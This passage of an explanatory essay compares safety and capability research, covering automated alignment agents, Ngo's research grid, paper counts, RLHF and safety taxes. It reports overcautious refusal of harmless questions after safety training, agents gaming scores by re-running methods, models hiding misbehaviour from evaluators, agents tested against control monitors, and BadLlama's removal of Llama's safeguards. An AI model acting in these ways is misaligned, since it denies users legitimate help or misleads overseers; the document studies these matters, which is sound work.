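Kapelko's stricter version, in which safety builds up gradually, is more pessimistic. Leaked money speeds up capability at once, whereas safety money takes time to work. At high funding, quadrupling the fund halves the time safety needs but cuts the time available to about a quarter. Any leakage will therefore make a large enough fund counterproductive, although a moderate one may still succeed.

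Several of the formula's assumptions are doubtful. First, it omits m, so safety improves only at a fixed background rate and through the fund. This excludes the critics' main claim, that capability work also contributes to safety. If leaked money also bought some safety, the funder could tolerate more leakage.

The model also divides each dollar between safety and capability, but in the difficult cases the same discovery fully serves both. For example, a tool for reading an AI system's internal workings remains just as useful for catching deception when engineers also use it to improve performance. Kapelko's proposed measure of ρ adds another problem because it is a correlation between benchmark scores, which can't be used to determine what fraction of a grant sped up capability.

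Kapelko says that each deal between laboratories brings deployment closer, and sets the fee accordingly. But the time limit used to derive the critical value omits this effect and includes only the speed-up from leaked money. More deals would shorten the time available even with no leakage.

Kapelko doesn't estimate the quantities in the formula from data, so a critical value calculated from it isn't an empirical finding. I accept the weaker point that more safety funding isn't automatically better when some of it speeds up capability.

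### Which side automated research speeds up

AI systems now do part of the research, which could change every number in these models. Speeding up capability and safety work equally would still change how fast the gap grows. In the invented example with spillovers, doubling both kinds of effort doubles the growth of the gap from 3.3 to 6.6 a year. If capability effort doubled, safety effort would have to rise almost sevenfold to keep that growth at 3.3.

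In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suspect that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capability research because safety is harder to measure. For instance, a system that hides its misbehaviour can make a failed safety method look successful. They also note that laws and institutions may not speed up along with the research, so faster progress could leave them less prepared even if safety research kept up.

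Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking automation, some of which would directly compare safety and capability research. Evaluators could test AI systems on both kinds of research task, or run trials that compare people, AI systems and mixed teams on each. Companies could also survey their staff to see whether safety teams gain as much from AI as pre-training teams do. Surveys are easy to run but rely on people's impressions of their own productivity, and existing tests mostly cover software engineering. Chan and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the gains differ between safety teams and others.

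There is also some evidence on the safety side. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examined whether the company's models could help alignment researchers as much as they help the people building the next models. In a larger study in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

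Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks, and the agents shared their findings before trying again. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model. The researchers hid one benchmark for each failure and rejected methods that significantly reduced scores in general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

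According to Anthropic's summary, the best method for each failure closed between 26% and 96% of the distance to a perfect safety score. Each of these methods also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for six researchers' proposals. Across the seven failures the researchers worked on, the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

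Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The best of many noisy scores is partly luck. A more telling result is that the agents did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 that didn't.

The safety fixes may also have reduced capability somewhat. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods passed the check because its samples were too small to reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. Anthropic's statement that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities" is therefore too strong.

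In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had received some but not most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training. This is the closest thing to evidence that a weaker system can help align its successor. But Sonnet 5 used the same audit to choose its best attempt, so the 65% is probably too high.

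This suggests that automation can greatly speed up safety research where a program can score the result. Programs can also score results in coding and mathematics, and probably in a larger share of capability research than of safety research. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability for this reason. Some failures might appear only after an agent has worked for days, so researchers couldn't test hundreds of fixes in half an hour each. Other failures may be too new or rare to have a benchmark.

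The agents' methods were also fairly conventional. On flattery, 98% of them used variations of one published technique, in which a model learns from its own unflattering answers. This work is valuable, but many researchers can do it in parallel, so it provides little evidence about whether AI can shorten the slow conceptual work in the 1,000-person-year model.

Automated researchers may also need supervision. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that re-ran the same method hoping for a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A more capable agent with worse motives could corrupt the measurements the whole method depends on.

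To find out whether automation helps safety or capability work more, researchers would have to give the same agents equal time and computing power on safety tasks and on capability tasks of similar difficulty. Chen and colleagues ran only the safety half of that experiment.

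## Sorting research into safety work and capability work

To run that experiment, somebody would first have to decide which tasks count as safety and which as capability. The algebra above depends on the same decision, because x and y stand for separate kinds of effort. Any claim that safety receives only a small percentage of AI research also depends on it.

The earlier definitions of capability and alignment describe AI systems. In *Defining alignment research* (2024), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that the two words are useful for systems but work badly as labels for research. He has three objections to calling a project alignment research to the extent that it can make AI more aligned, and capability research to the extent that it can make AI more capable.

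### Ngo's objections

Sorting research into safety work and capability work is hard partly because nobody can reliably predict what a piece of research will be good for. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars ended up with laws for objects on Earth, and Darwin's study of barnacles and finches led him to principles that apply to all living things. Ngo expects big discoveries about neural networks to be just as widely useful.

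Ngo also lists alignment work that has already improved capability or plausibly will. RLHF made language models more obedient and better at carrying out tasks. "Scalable oversight", the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check, can catch misbehaviour and also produce better training data. He cites a paper in which AI critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied mathematical theories of idealised agents, kept its work secret partly because it thought the results might advance capability.

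Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. The harder someone thinks alignment is, the more of the existing research looks useless or harmful to them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, sees most of it that way, while Paul Christiano has defended research on RLHF and on language-model agents. Because they expect different catastrophes, two people could therefore agree on all of RLHF's effects and still disagree about whether it was safety work.

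Finally, most machine-learning research is neither safety work nor capability work, at least for people whose concern is AGI. It improves performance in a narrow area, such as reading X-rays, and is unlikely to matter elsewhere. Ngo calls this "applications research" and thinks it makes some popular comparisons between the numbers of capability and alignment researchers very misleading. If eight of the ten units of capability effort in the earlier invented example were applications research, only two would remain for each unit of safety effort.

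The objection about prediction is most convincing for single papers, and much less so for clear cases such as faster chips.

### A grid in place of two boxes

Ngo replaces the two labels with two questions about a project. One is how rare and severe the project's target failures are. Most machine-learning researchers try to improve a model's average performance. Alignment researchers mainly want to prevent its worst misbehaviour, which may be very rare and occur mostly when the model predicts that it won't be caught. Ngo compares this with cybersecurity. Ideally, ordinary programmers would build security into everything they wrote, but in practice very secure systems require different skills and a team that treats security as its main job.

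The other way to sort projects is by how deeply they try to understand the model. Engineering aims to make something work. What Ngo calls "behaviourist" science studies how training leads to behaviour, and "cognitivist" science studies what happens inside the model. He borrows the terms from psychology, where researchers found that they couldn't explain language or animal behaviour by reward and punishment alone. Ngo expects behaviourist explanations of AI to be incomplete too, since people can't deduce a system's motives just by watching what it does.

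Together the two questions give a grid, with Ngo's own examples in the cells.

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Behaviourist science | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Cognitivist science | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail. AI control tries to prevent harm even from a system trying to cause it. Mechanistic interpretability studies how a network computes its answers, and agent foundations is the kind of theory MIRI studied. Ngo defines capability research as work near the top-left corner and alignment research as work near the bottom-right, with a spectrum between them.

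Some projects are easy to classify. A company that trains a larger model on more chips is doing average-case engineering, and few people would object to calling that capability research.

The flattery fixes that Anthropic's automated researchers developed are harder to classify. They were training methods, so they belong in the top row, and their resemblance to RLHF suggests the middle column. But the agents were trying to raise benchmark scores, which are averages over many test questions. Judged by that goal, the work belongs in the same cell as scaling, although the people who commissioned it call it alignment research.

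Suppose another team builds a monitor that blocks an agent's dangerous commands, then tests it against an agent told to get past it. This work is AI control, and it clearly concerns the worst case. Whether it is science or engineering is arguable, since the team is mostly building a tool.

A fourth team maps the parts of a network that become active when a model lies. Ngo would presumably put this under mechanistic interpretability, in the middle column. The project belongs further right if the team wants to catch rare lies by a model that hides them well. Engineers who use the same map to push the model towards better answers are doing something close to ordinary capability work.

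Ngo admits that the placements are subjective. He put adversarial robustness under engineering, even though it has attracted a lot of rigorous science, because the best defences still seem rather improvised to him. A project's distance from the bottom-right corner also doesn't determine its priority for funding. When a commenter said it wasn't important for people to move from scalable oversight to agent foundations, Ngo agreed and said that feasibility should count as well.

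### Methods that can afford to fail

A published review of Ngo's post accepts the general idea but changes both questions. It replaces "average-case or worst-case" with "fragile or robust". A fragile method works if people can tolerate failures and fix the system after each one until they are satisfied, but a robust method is necessary when they can't tolerate even one. The reviewer prefers these terms because it isn't clear which situations to average over, and because a rare failure may have a systematic cause.

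The reviewer also replaces "behaviourist or cognitivist" with "surface-level or explanatory" (the reviewer's word for explanatory is "gears-level"). A study can look inside a model and still be superficial if, for example, it finds only that changing some setting improves performance. Two further questions are whether the research deals with the human side of alignment, since people are often confused about what they want, and whether its claims are precise. Precision alone isn't enough, because a formula can predict a model's performance from its size without explaining that performance.

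Changing the categories to "fragile or robust" helps with forecasting. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the company can correct the fault and sell a better agent, so a fragile method may be good enough. But nobody could count on correcting a system after it had taken over. The change also makes the flattery fixes easier to classify, since trying a method, scoring it and trying again is a fragile approach.

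But neither version separates research that helps alignment from research that helps capability. The reviewer concedes that robust and explanatory work often helps capability too, and claims only that fragile, surface-level work is often enough to advance capability but probably not to solve alignment. If that is right, the grid helps identify what alignment requires, but a project in the best corner could still make dangerous systems arrive sooner.

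### Who uses the result

Another AI researcher, who has followed debates about existential risk for about fifteen years, thinks that whether a technical result is safe always depends on who uses it and how. An obedient AI system will help its user write the code for an unsafe AGI, and a truthful one will answer that user's questions. Tools for understanding models also help developers build the next ones faster. On this view, no field of research, including alignment, is certain to help humanity.

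He also rejects the common assumption that research either makes humanity safer or brings AGI closer. He says advances in alignment almost always bring AGI closer, because companies immediately use them to improve their products and their own programming tools. An earlier AGI could also sometimes be safer, because one that came much later might find a huge stock of computing power that it could suddenly exploit. Researchers should therefore think about who will receive their results and what those people will do with them.

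One reader replied that alignment has succeeded even if an obedient AI helps somebody destroy the world. If AI nobody can direct is much more dangerous than AI that obeys the wrong people, then research on obedience is likely to help on balance, even if the researcher doesn't know who will use it. This seems right as far as it goes. Results aren't necessarily equally dangerous just because all of them can do harm in some hands.

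The original argument is more persuasive about particular cases. Another reader called some technical work overwhelmingly positive, including BadLlama, a demonstration that people could get around the safeguards on Meta's Llama model. Someone replied that the demonstration was good partly because its results were public. If a shady company had been the only one to know them, it could have used them to remove the safeguards for its own purposes.

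Even so, people who hand out money and jobs need a rough way to sort research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of a May 2026 meeting held to increase public and private investment in safety research so that it keeps pace with capability. No government could act on that goal without deciding what counts as safety research. A label is good enough for that purpose if the projects that carry it do more good on average than the ones that don't, though some of them will do harm. For a large grant, the funder could also ask who is likely to use the results.

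Some people would drop the labels and list each project's effect on each risk. Scalable oversight might reduce the risk that an AI system learns the wrong goals from poor feedback, but increase the risk of misuse or an arms race by making AI more profitable. Such a list would be more informative than a label, but a funder would still have to decide whether the overall effect was good or bad. That depends on which dangers are largest, and people would still disagree about that.

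### Four ways to sort

**The researcher's intention.** In the comments on Ngo's post, one reader defines alignment research as work whose goals are "primarily about how to make AIs aligned". He thinks intentions are easier to judge than long-term effects because people usually state their motives. Ngo replies with the example of a team that trains a new frontier model so that alignment researchers can study it. This is alignment research by intention, even though the team has built the same model a capability team would have built.

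Ngo's other example is Chris Olah, a leading figure in interpretability, who he thinks has done more for alignment than almost anyone. Someone could read all of Olah's interpretability papers without learning whether he was motivated by alignment or by curiosity. Another commenter considers the same work almost irrelevant to alignment and blames the motives behind it. Ngo also worries that grants would go to people who profess the right beliefs. Even the defender of the rule agrees that funders should judge whether the proposed research looks useful, rather than the researcher's intentions.

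Sorting research by technique or topic is quick, and a computer can do it, but many topics belong on both sides. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide for researchers who want to work on both, lists factual accuracy, instruction-following, interpretability and scalable oversight, among others. Sorted this way, the AI critics that found errors in ChatGPT's training data count as safety work, even when a company uses them only to make a better product.

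Another way to sort research is to measure its effect by testing a system before and after the work. This avoids guessing about motives, but it misclassifies research whose benefit depends on how people respond to it. For example, removing Llama's safeguards measurably made the model less safe, although the purpose was to warn the public. The method also can't classify a theory that changes no model, because there is no effect to measure.

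One rule sorts research by whether a company would have done the work anyway. It comes closest to what a donor wants to know, but it gives strange results when used to measure protection. Under this rule, the safeguards against biological weapons that companies added in 2025 count as ordinary business because the companies paid for them, even though they may prevent mass deaths.

The table applies all four rules to the same projects.

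| Project | Intention | Method | Measured effect | Done anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model trained for alignment researchers to study | Safety | Capability | Mostly capability | Probably, so not safety |
| AI critics that correct training data | Depends on the team | Safety | Both | Probably, so not safety |
| Public demonstration that removes safeguards | Safety | Unclear | Less safety | Probably not, so safety |
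| Safeguards against biological weapons | Safety | Safety | Safety | Yes, so not safety |

A single figure for "safety research" can't serve both someone estimating how dangerous the world will be and a donor deciding where to give, because the two need different rules for what to count. The estimate should include the biological safeguards, whoever paid for them, while the donor should leave them out if companies will provide them regardless.

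### What the counts include

Most counts of safety papers sort by method or topic. For *Still a drop in the bucket*, Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) trained a program to find articles that met a deliberately broad definition of safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted generative AI papers on safety and reliability. A newer count uses a language model to read the title and abstract of every paper accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences, and puts reliability in a separate class.

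| Papers | Total | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI articles, 2018–2023 (ETO) | Not stated | About 45,000 | About 2% |
| Generative AI papers, January 2020 to March 2025 (Strauss and colleagues) | 9,439 | 1,178 | 12.5% |
| Papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | 55,794 | 2,328 | 4.2% |

Safety work's share of papers at the conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though one of the three conferences hasn't taken place yet this year. The three overall percentages aren't comparable because they are based on different definitions and different pools of papers.

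A better test is to sort the same papers twice. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap!* (2025) used keywords and a language model to find papers on AI safety and AI ethics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) compares those labels with its own for 4,317 papers. The two mostly agree on which papers are about ethics. But of the 1,882 papers that *Mind the Gap!* labels as safety, *Whose Safety?* classifies only 27.3% as safety, 31.0% as reliability, 32.1% as general machine learning and the rest as ethics. Including the safety papers it finds in the other categories, *Whose Safety?* counts about 680, little more than a third of the *Mind the Gap!* total.

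The main reason is that Roytburg and Miller include robustness, uncertainty and verification. Some of the other papers merely use safety vocabulary in a different sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning. There is a case for the broad definition, since *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) describes AI safety as a natural extension of traditional engineering safety, which has always been concerned with reliable products. But the choice of definition affects the dispute with the critics, because it's easy to show that companies produce a lot of safety for commercial reasons if reliability counts as safety, and they appear to produce much less if it doesn't.

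Research can also stop being counted as safety work because it succeeds. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field based on a database of its events and grants, finds 25 papers on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. It attributes the increase to RLHF changing from a safety topic into standard practice. If methods lose the safety label once industry adopts them, the work still labeled as safety will always look neglected, however much industry contributes to safety.

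The conference papers are also spread unevenly across safety topics. Interpretability has 657 papers. In Ngo's worst-case column, adversarial robustness has 298, agent foundations has 27 and AI control has 9. Much safety research appears in blog posts, reports and workshops rather than at conferences, so the real imbalance may be smaller.

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at these conferences had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, although the search probably missed about a tenth of the links. This supports the critics' view that safety work extends well beyond the people who call themselves the safety community. It doesn't show that commercial motives explain the other papers, since university researchers also write many of them.

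Staff counts come closer to sorting by intention, because they start from organisations with a declared interest in safety. One estimate for 2025 gives about 600 full-time technical safety workers and 500 in areas such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. It lists 40 technical workers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, so it presumably leaves out most of the people there who train models to follow instructions. The figures are rough. The list gave 10 technical staff for one Californian research centre, but a member of the centre said there were about 18, and the list includes another organisation twice.

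Counts of grants rely on the funder's stated purpose. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds about $335 million in individually listed grants from 2024 to mid-2026, with government money now the largest part. The total excludes what companies spend on their own safety teams. An older grant shows the weakness of sorting by purpose. In 2017, the foundation Open Philanthropy gave $30 million for general support to OpenAI, which later built ChatGPT, and *A Genealogy of AI Safety* includes this grant in the foundation's spending on technical safety.

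Companies' publications don't reliably show how much of their effort goes to safety. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke had a language model classify 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind by title. The share of Anthropic's posts classified as safety work fell over time, which surprised Finke. But readers pointed out that he had missed posts on Anthropic's separate alignment site. They also said that the leading companies rarely publish research that improves their best models, while many still publish commercially useful safety work. A company could therefore have a high share of safety publications while devoting very little of its effort to safety.

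These counts show that research labeled as safety work has grown quickly from a small base, but none of them sorts that research by its measured effect or by whether companies would have done it anyway.

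## What training models to follow instructions did to their usefulness

Researchers have measured the effects of RLHF on both safety and capability. The best-known results come from InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain that GPT-3 needed this training because it was a base model, and customers wanted a model that did what they asked.

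### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

About 40 contractors supplied the human feedback. They first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, many of which customers had typed into OpenAI's website. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers.

Next, the contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score, r. Training adjusted the scores until the difference between two of them predicted which answer a person would choose:

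P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 50%. If A scores two points higher, the chance is 88%. The scores reflect whatever people approve of, which can include flattery.

Finally, the model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model close to the version that had imitated the contractors, because optimizing too hard for the score may produce answers that the reward model rates highly but people dislike.

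OpenAI tested the InstructGPT models on prompts from customers whose data it had kept out of training. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable connection strengths in the network) to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences.

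The training also took little computation. For the largest model, the imitation step took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 to pre-train GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations per second.) Ouyang and colleagues concluded that more investment in alignment was a better use of money than larger models, at least for their customers' tasks. This gives the critics a very strong example of alignment work that is commercially worth its cost, but it doesn't show whether somebody would have developed the method anyway.

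But OpenAI trained InstructGPT to align with the user, putting helpfulness first even when the user asked for something harmful. The model followed instructions better than GPT-3, including harmful ones. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but much more toxic text when told to be toxic.

### More able, or easier to use?

A model may do better after training because it has gained an ability, or because an ability it already had has become easier to draw out. A rough way to tell is to give the untrained model as much help as possible, such as a careful prompt and worked examples. If it then does as well as the trained one, it already had the ability. Under the working definition, only a new ability counts as a gain in capability, while making an existing one easier to draw out raises effectiveness.

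InstructGPT's improvement seems to have been mostly of the second kind. OpenAI also tested GPT-3 with opening text meant to get it to follow instructions. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text, and OpenAI used the better one. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to this prompted GPT-3 71% of the time, down from 85% without the prompt. Since 50% would be a tie, an hour or two of work on the prompt removed two-fifths of InstructGPT's lead.

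The examples in the paper suggest the same thing, though the researchers chose the prompts to make a point. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote a list of other story requests, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When asked what a list in a computer program was for, GPT-3 gave an answer about half the time. Ouyang and colleagues say GPT-3 could do such tasks but needed more careful prompting.

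The rest of InstructGPT's lead may reflect new ability, or only the lack of an even better prompt. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 when answering from a supplied text (21% of the time, compared with 41%), which could have either explanation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on safety evaluation, discusses the broader hypothesis that some post-training more readily changes how a model responds and what it refuses than what it knows. The survey finds evidence compatible with this in particular models, but no evidence that post-training affects only style.

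The difference affects when a forecaster should expect a danger to arrive. If pre-training has already given a model a dangerous ability, someone patient enough may be able to draw it out even if the company hasn't made the model easy to use.

### The alignment tax

Training GPT-3 into InstructGPT lowered its scores on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, and on French-to-English translation. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary next-text prediction into the reinforcement learning, and the contractors liked the resulting model about as much as the earlier version. It beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed on the other three.

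Customers had little reason to mind lower scores on the standard tests, which mostly measure classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of their use of the models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax. Wiktionary traces the term to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *alignment tax* defines it as the extra cost of making sure a system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. The tax can range from zero, which leaves nobody a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to a loss of all performance, which makes the aligned system useless.

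Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, divides the tax into three in his essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

A performance tax is a loss of ability on some task compared with the unaligned model. Leike suggests measuring it by the extra computing power that the aligned model needs to catch up. If it always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers for one task in ten, the tax is 30%. (Leike says 40%, but that counts the first answer as an extra.)

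The development tax is the cost of staff, human feedback and computing. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT is 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, which is much more than its share of the computing. He thinks most of this cost doesn't depend on the size of the model.

The remaining alignment tax is delay. OpenAI took about nine months to turn GPT-3 into an aligned product. By around the start of 2023, reusing data and code had cut this to about three months. Leike warns that the delay could grow again once models do work that people struggle to judge, because the old methods will stop working.

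Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market. Yet he also says the tax on "usability" was strongly negative, because most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to a similar-sized model that wasn't trained to follow instructions. OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safeguards that got in the way of some legitimate uses, and competitors with fewer safeguards attracted more users, though Leike notes that the products differed in other ways too. People call both obedience and refusal alignment, but obedience seems to have earned OpenAI money, while refusal may have lost it some.

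A company can afford a much higher tax on AI systems that do alignment research for it, because those systems don't have to compete for customers. If the research needed computing worth 1% of the cost of developing the next system, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%.

### A tax that depended on size

Two early studies by Anthropic found that the alignment tax fell mainly on small models. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) put 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each question. On two tests of Python programming, HumanEval and QuixBugs, this made the smaller models significantly worse and the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, noticeably better.

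Prompting is the clearest case of drawing out existing ability, because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. The large models could already write the better programs. By the same reasoning, the small models lost no ability when their scores fell, since the scores would recover once the prompt was removed. On Lambada, a language test, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every model size, but trivial formatting changes affected them much more.

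*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports how RLHF changed models' average score on seven tests, including HellaSwag, Lambada and the general-knowledge quiz TriviaQA. RLHF badly hurt the small models' scores. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved on every test except TriviaQA, and Bai and colleagues call this improvement an "alignment bonus".

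However, that bonus appeared only when the models answered without examples. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the large models did about as well as they had before RLHF. The examples probably already showed the models what to do, so RLHF had little more ability to elicit. RLHF also improved the programming of models that had previously trained on code, and Bai and colleagues presume that this came from better instruction-following. Neither result gives much reason to think RLHF made the models more capable.

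Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic was also training its models to be harmless, which conflicted with making them helpful. A reward model trained only on helpfulness ratings did much worse than chance at predicting which answers people would find harmless, and the reverse was also true. Training on both kinds of rating worked much better, especially in large models. So a model can do no worse on general tests even though its developer has to trade some helpfulness for safety.

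### The safety tax on reasoning models

The question came up again in 2025 with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions with suitable refusals. They tried two sets of refusals: DirectRefusal, which they made themselves, has a short fixed thought before each refusal, while SafeChain has long reasoning instead. The training took 10 to 15 minutes.

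They measured accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and advanced science questions (GPQA), and counted harmful answers to 1,000 other questions.

| Stage | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
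| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The second row shows that capability work does not automatically improve safety. Training the model to reason better more than tripled its rate of harmful answers. DirectRefusal then almost eliminated the harmful answers, but left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it was trained from.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their results on two other models don't really support that. SafeChain cost a DeepSeek model only one point on GPQA, but it reduced harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO32B, lost eight points on GPQA without becoming any safer, which is a failure of training rather than a trade-off.

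The cause of the low scores is also unclear. DirectRefusal gives a model 1,000 examples of very short thinking, so the model may have started to think briefly about mathematics too. This seems more likely than that it lost its mathematical ability in ten minutes, but accuracy scores alone can't show which happened.

### Refusing more without reasoning worse

A model that turns down more requests hasn't necessarily become less able. The two are easy to confuse if researchers report only one number. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the safety tax on reasoning as the drop in performance from before safety training to after it, or zero if there is no drop:

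Tax = max(0, J_before − J_after)

Here, J is the model's performance on reasoning tasks. This definition does not account for needless refusals, although they are a common result of safety training (*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, 2026).

*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately. It compares six kinds of safety training, including its own method, ThinkSafe, on seven small reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families. The table gives part of the results. Reasoning is the average over four tests, needless refusals are refusals of harmless questions in the XSTest test, and harmful answers are those on HarmBench.

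| Model and training | Reasoning | Needless refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, original | 45.0% | 5.2% | 68.4% |
| with DirectRefusal | 40.6% | 83.6% | 43.9% |
| with ThinkSafe | 44.0% | 6.4% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 76.1% | 0.4% | 35.1% |
| with DirectRefusal | 78.0% | 37.6% | 24.4% |
| with ThinkSafe | 78.4% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| R1-Distill-8B, original | 67.7% | 0.4% | 52.3% |
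| with DirectRefusal | 62.9% | 50.0% | 32.4% |
| with ThinkSafe | 67.6% | 1.6% | 27.1% |

After DirectRefusal training, Qwen3-8B refused more than a third of harmless questions but scored higher on reasoning, so it would be a worse product even though it was no less capable.

All six methods lowered the reasoning score of the smallest Qwen3 model and raised that of the largest, which resembles Anthropic's earlier finding about size. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because all six also lowered the score of the DeepSeek model with eight billion parameters.

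Qwen3-8B's GPQA score before training probably understated its knowledge, so its gains also don't show that safety training added any knowledge of science or mathematics. Every method raised its GPQA score by at least seven points, even DirectRefusal, whose examples contain no science. Before training, the model had scored slightly lower than the Qwen3 model half its size.

Commercial systems can also refuse more without the underlying model losing ability. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, released in June, as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is the public one. *Behold Mythos!* explains that separate classifiers check Fable 5's prompts for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. When they flag a prompt, Fable 5 either refuses or hands the request to an older, weaker model. According to Digital Applied (2026), which summarises Anthropic's documentation,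 this happened in 20.9% of trials on Terminal-Bench, a programming test. As a result, Fable 5 scored slightly below Mythos 5 on most programming tests, even though the underlying model is equally capable.

### Attempts to lower the tax

ThinkSafe draws out a model's existing ability to recognise harm and uses it to make the model safer. Lee and colleagues tell the model that a prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, then record its reasoning and refusal. A separate program discards unsafe responses, and the researchers train the model to respond in the same way without the hint. The method doesn't work without the ability to recognise harm, and Lee and colleagues concede that a base model without any safety training might lack it.

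The model is trained on its own output, which seems to be why its reasoning suffers so little. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on refusals from a DeepSeek model of similar size, its reasoning score fell by 22.6 points. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also attributes this kind of loss to training examples that are unlike the model's own output. Rewriting the examples to resemble that output raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% on DirectRefusal and 21.2% on another dataset, compared with ordinary training.

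*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) takes this further by correcting the answers that a model writes during training. Across five model configurations, this method beat ThinkSafe by an average of 4 points on safety and 3 on reasoning.

However, preserving more of a model's performance during safety training may mean a longer delay. On Qwen3-0.6B, ThinkSafe took about three hours, including the time to generate its data. A method that also corrects the model's answers during training took 37 hours and scored less than one point higher on safety and nearly two points higher on reasoning. Those hours are trivial for a tiny model, but a twelvefold difference might matter to a company with a very large one.

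ThinkSafe's safety scores may be somewhat too high, because the same program, Llama Guard 3, filtered its training data and judged whether its answers were harmful. The model may partly have learned to write answers that Llama Guard 3 classifies as harmless. Lee and colleagues also tested only single questions, whereas the worst accidents with agents happen over many steps.

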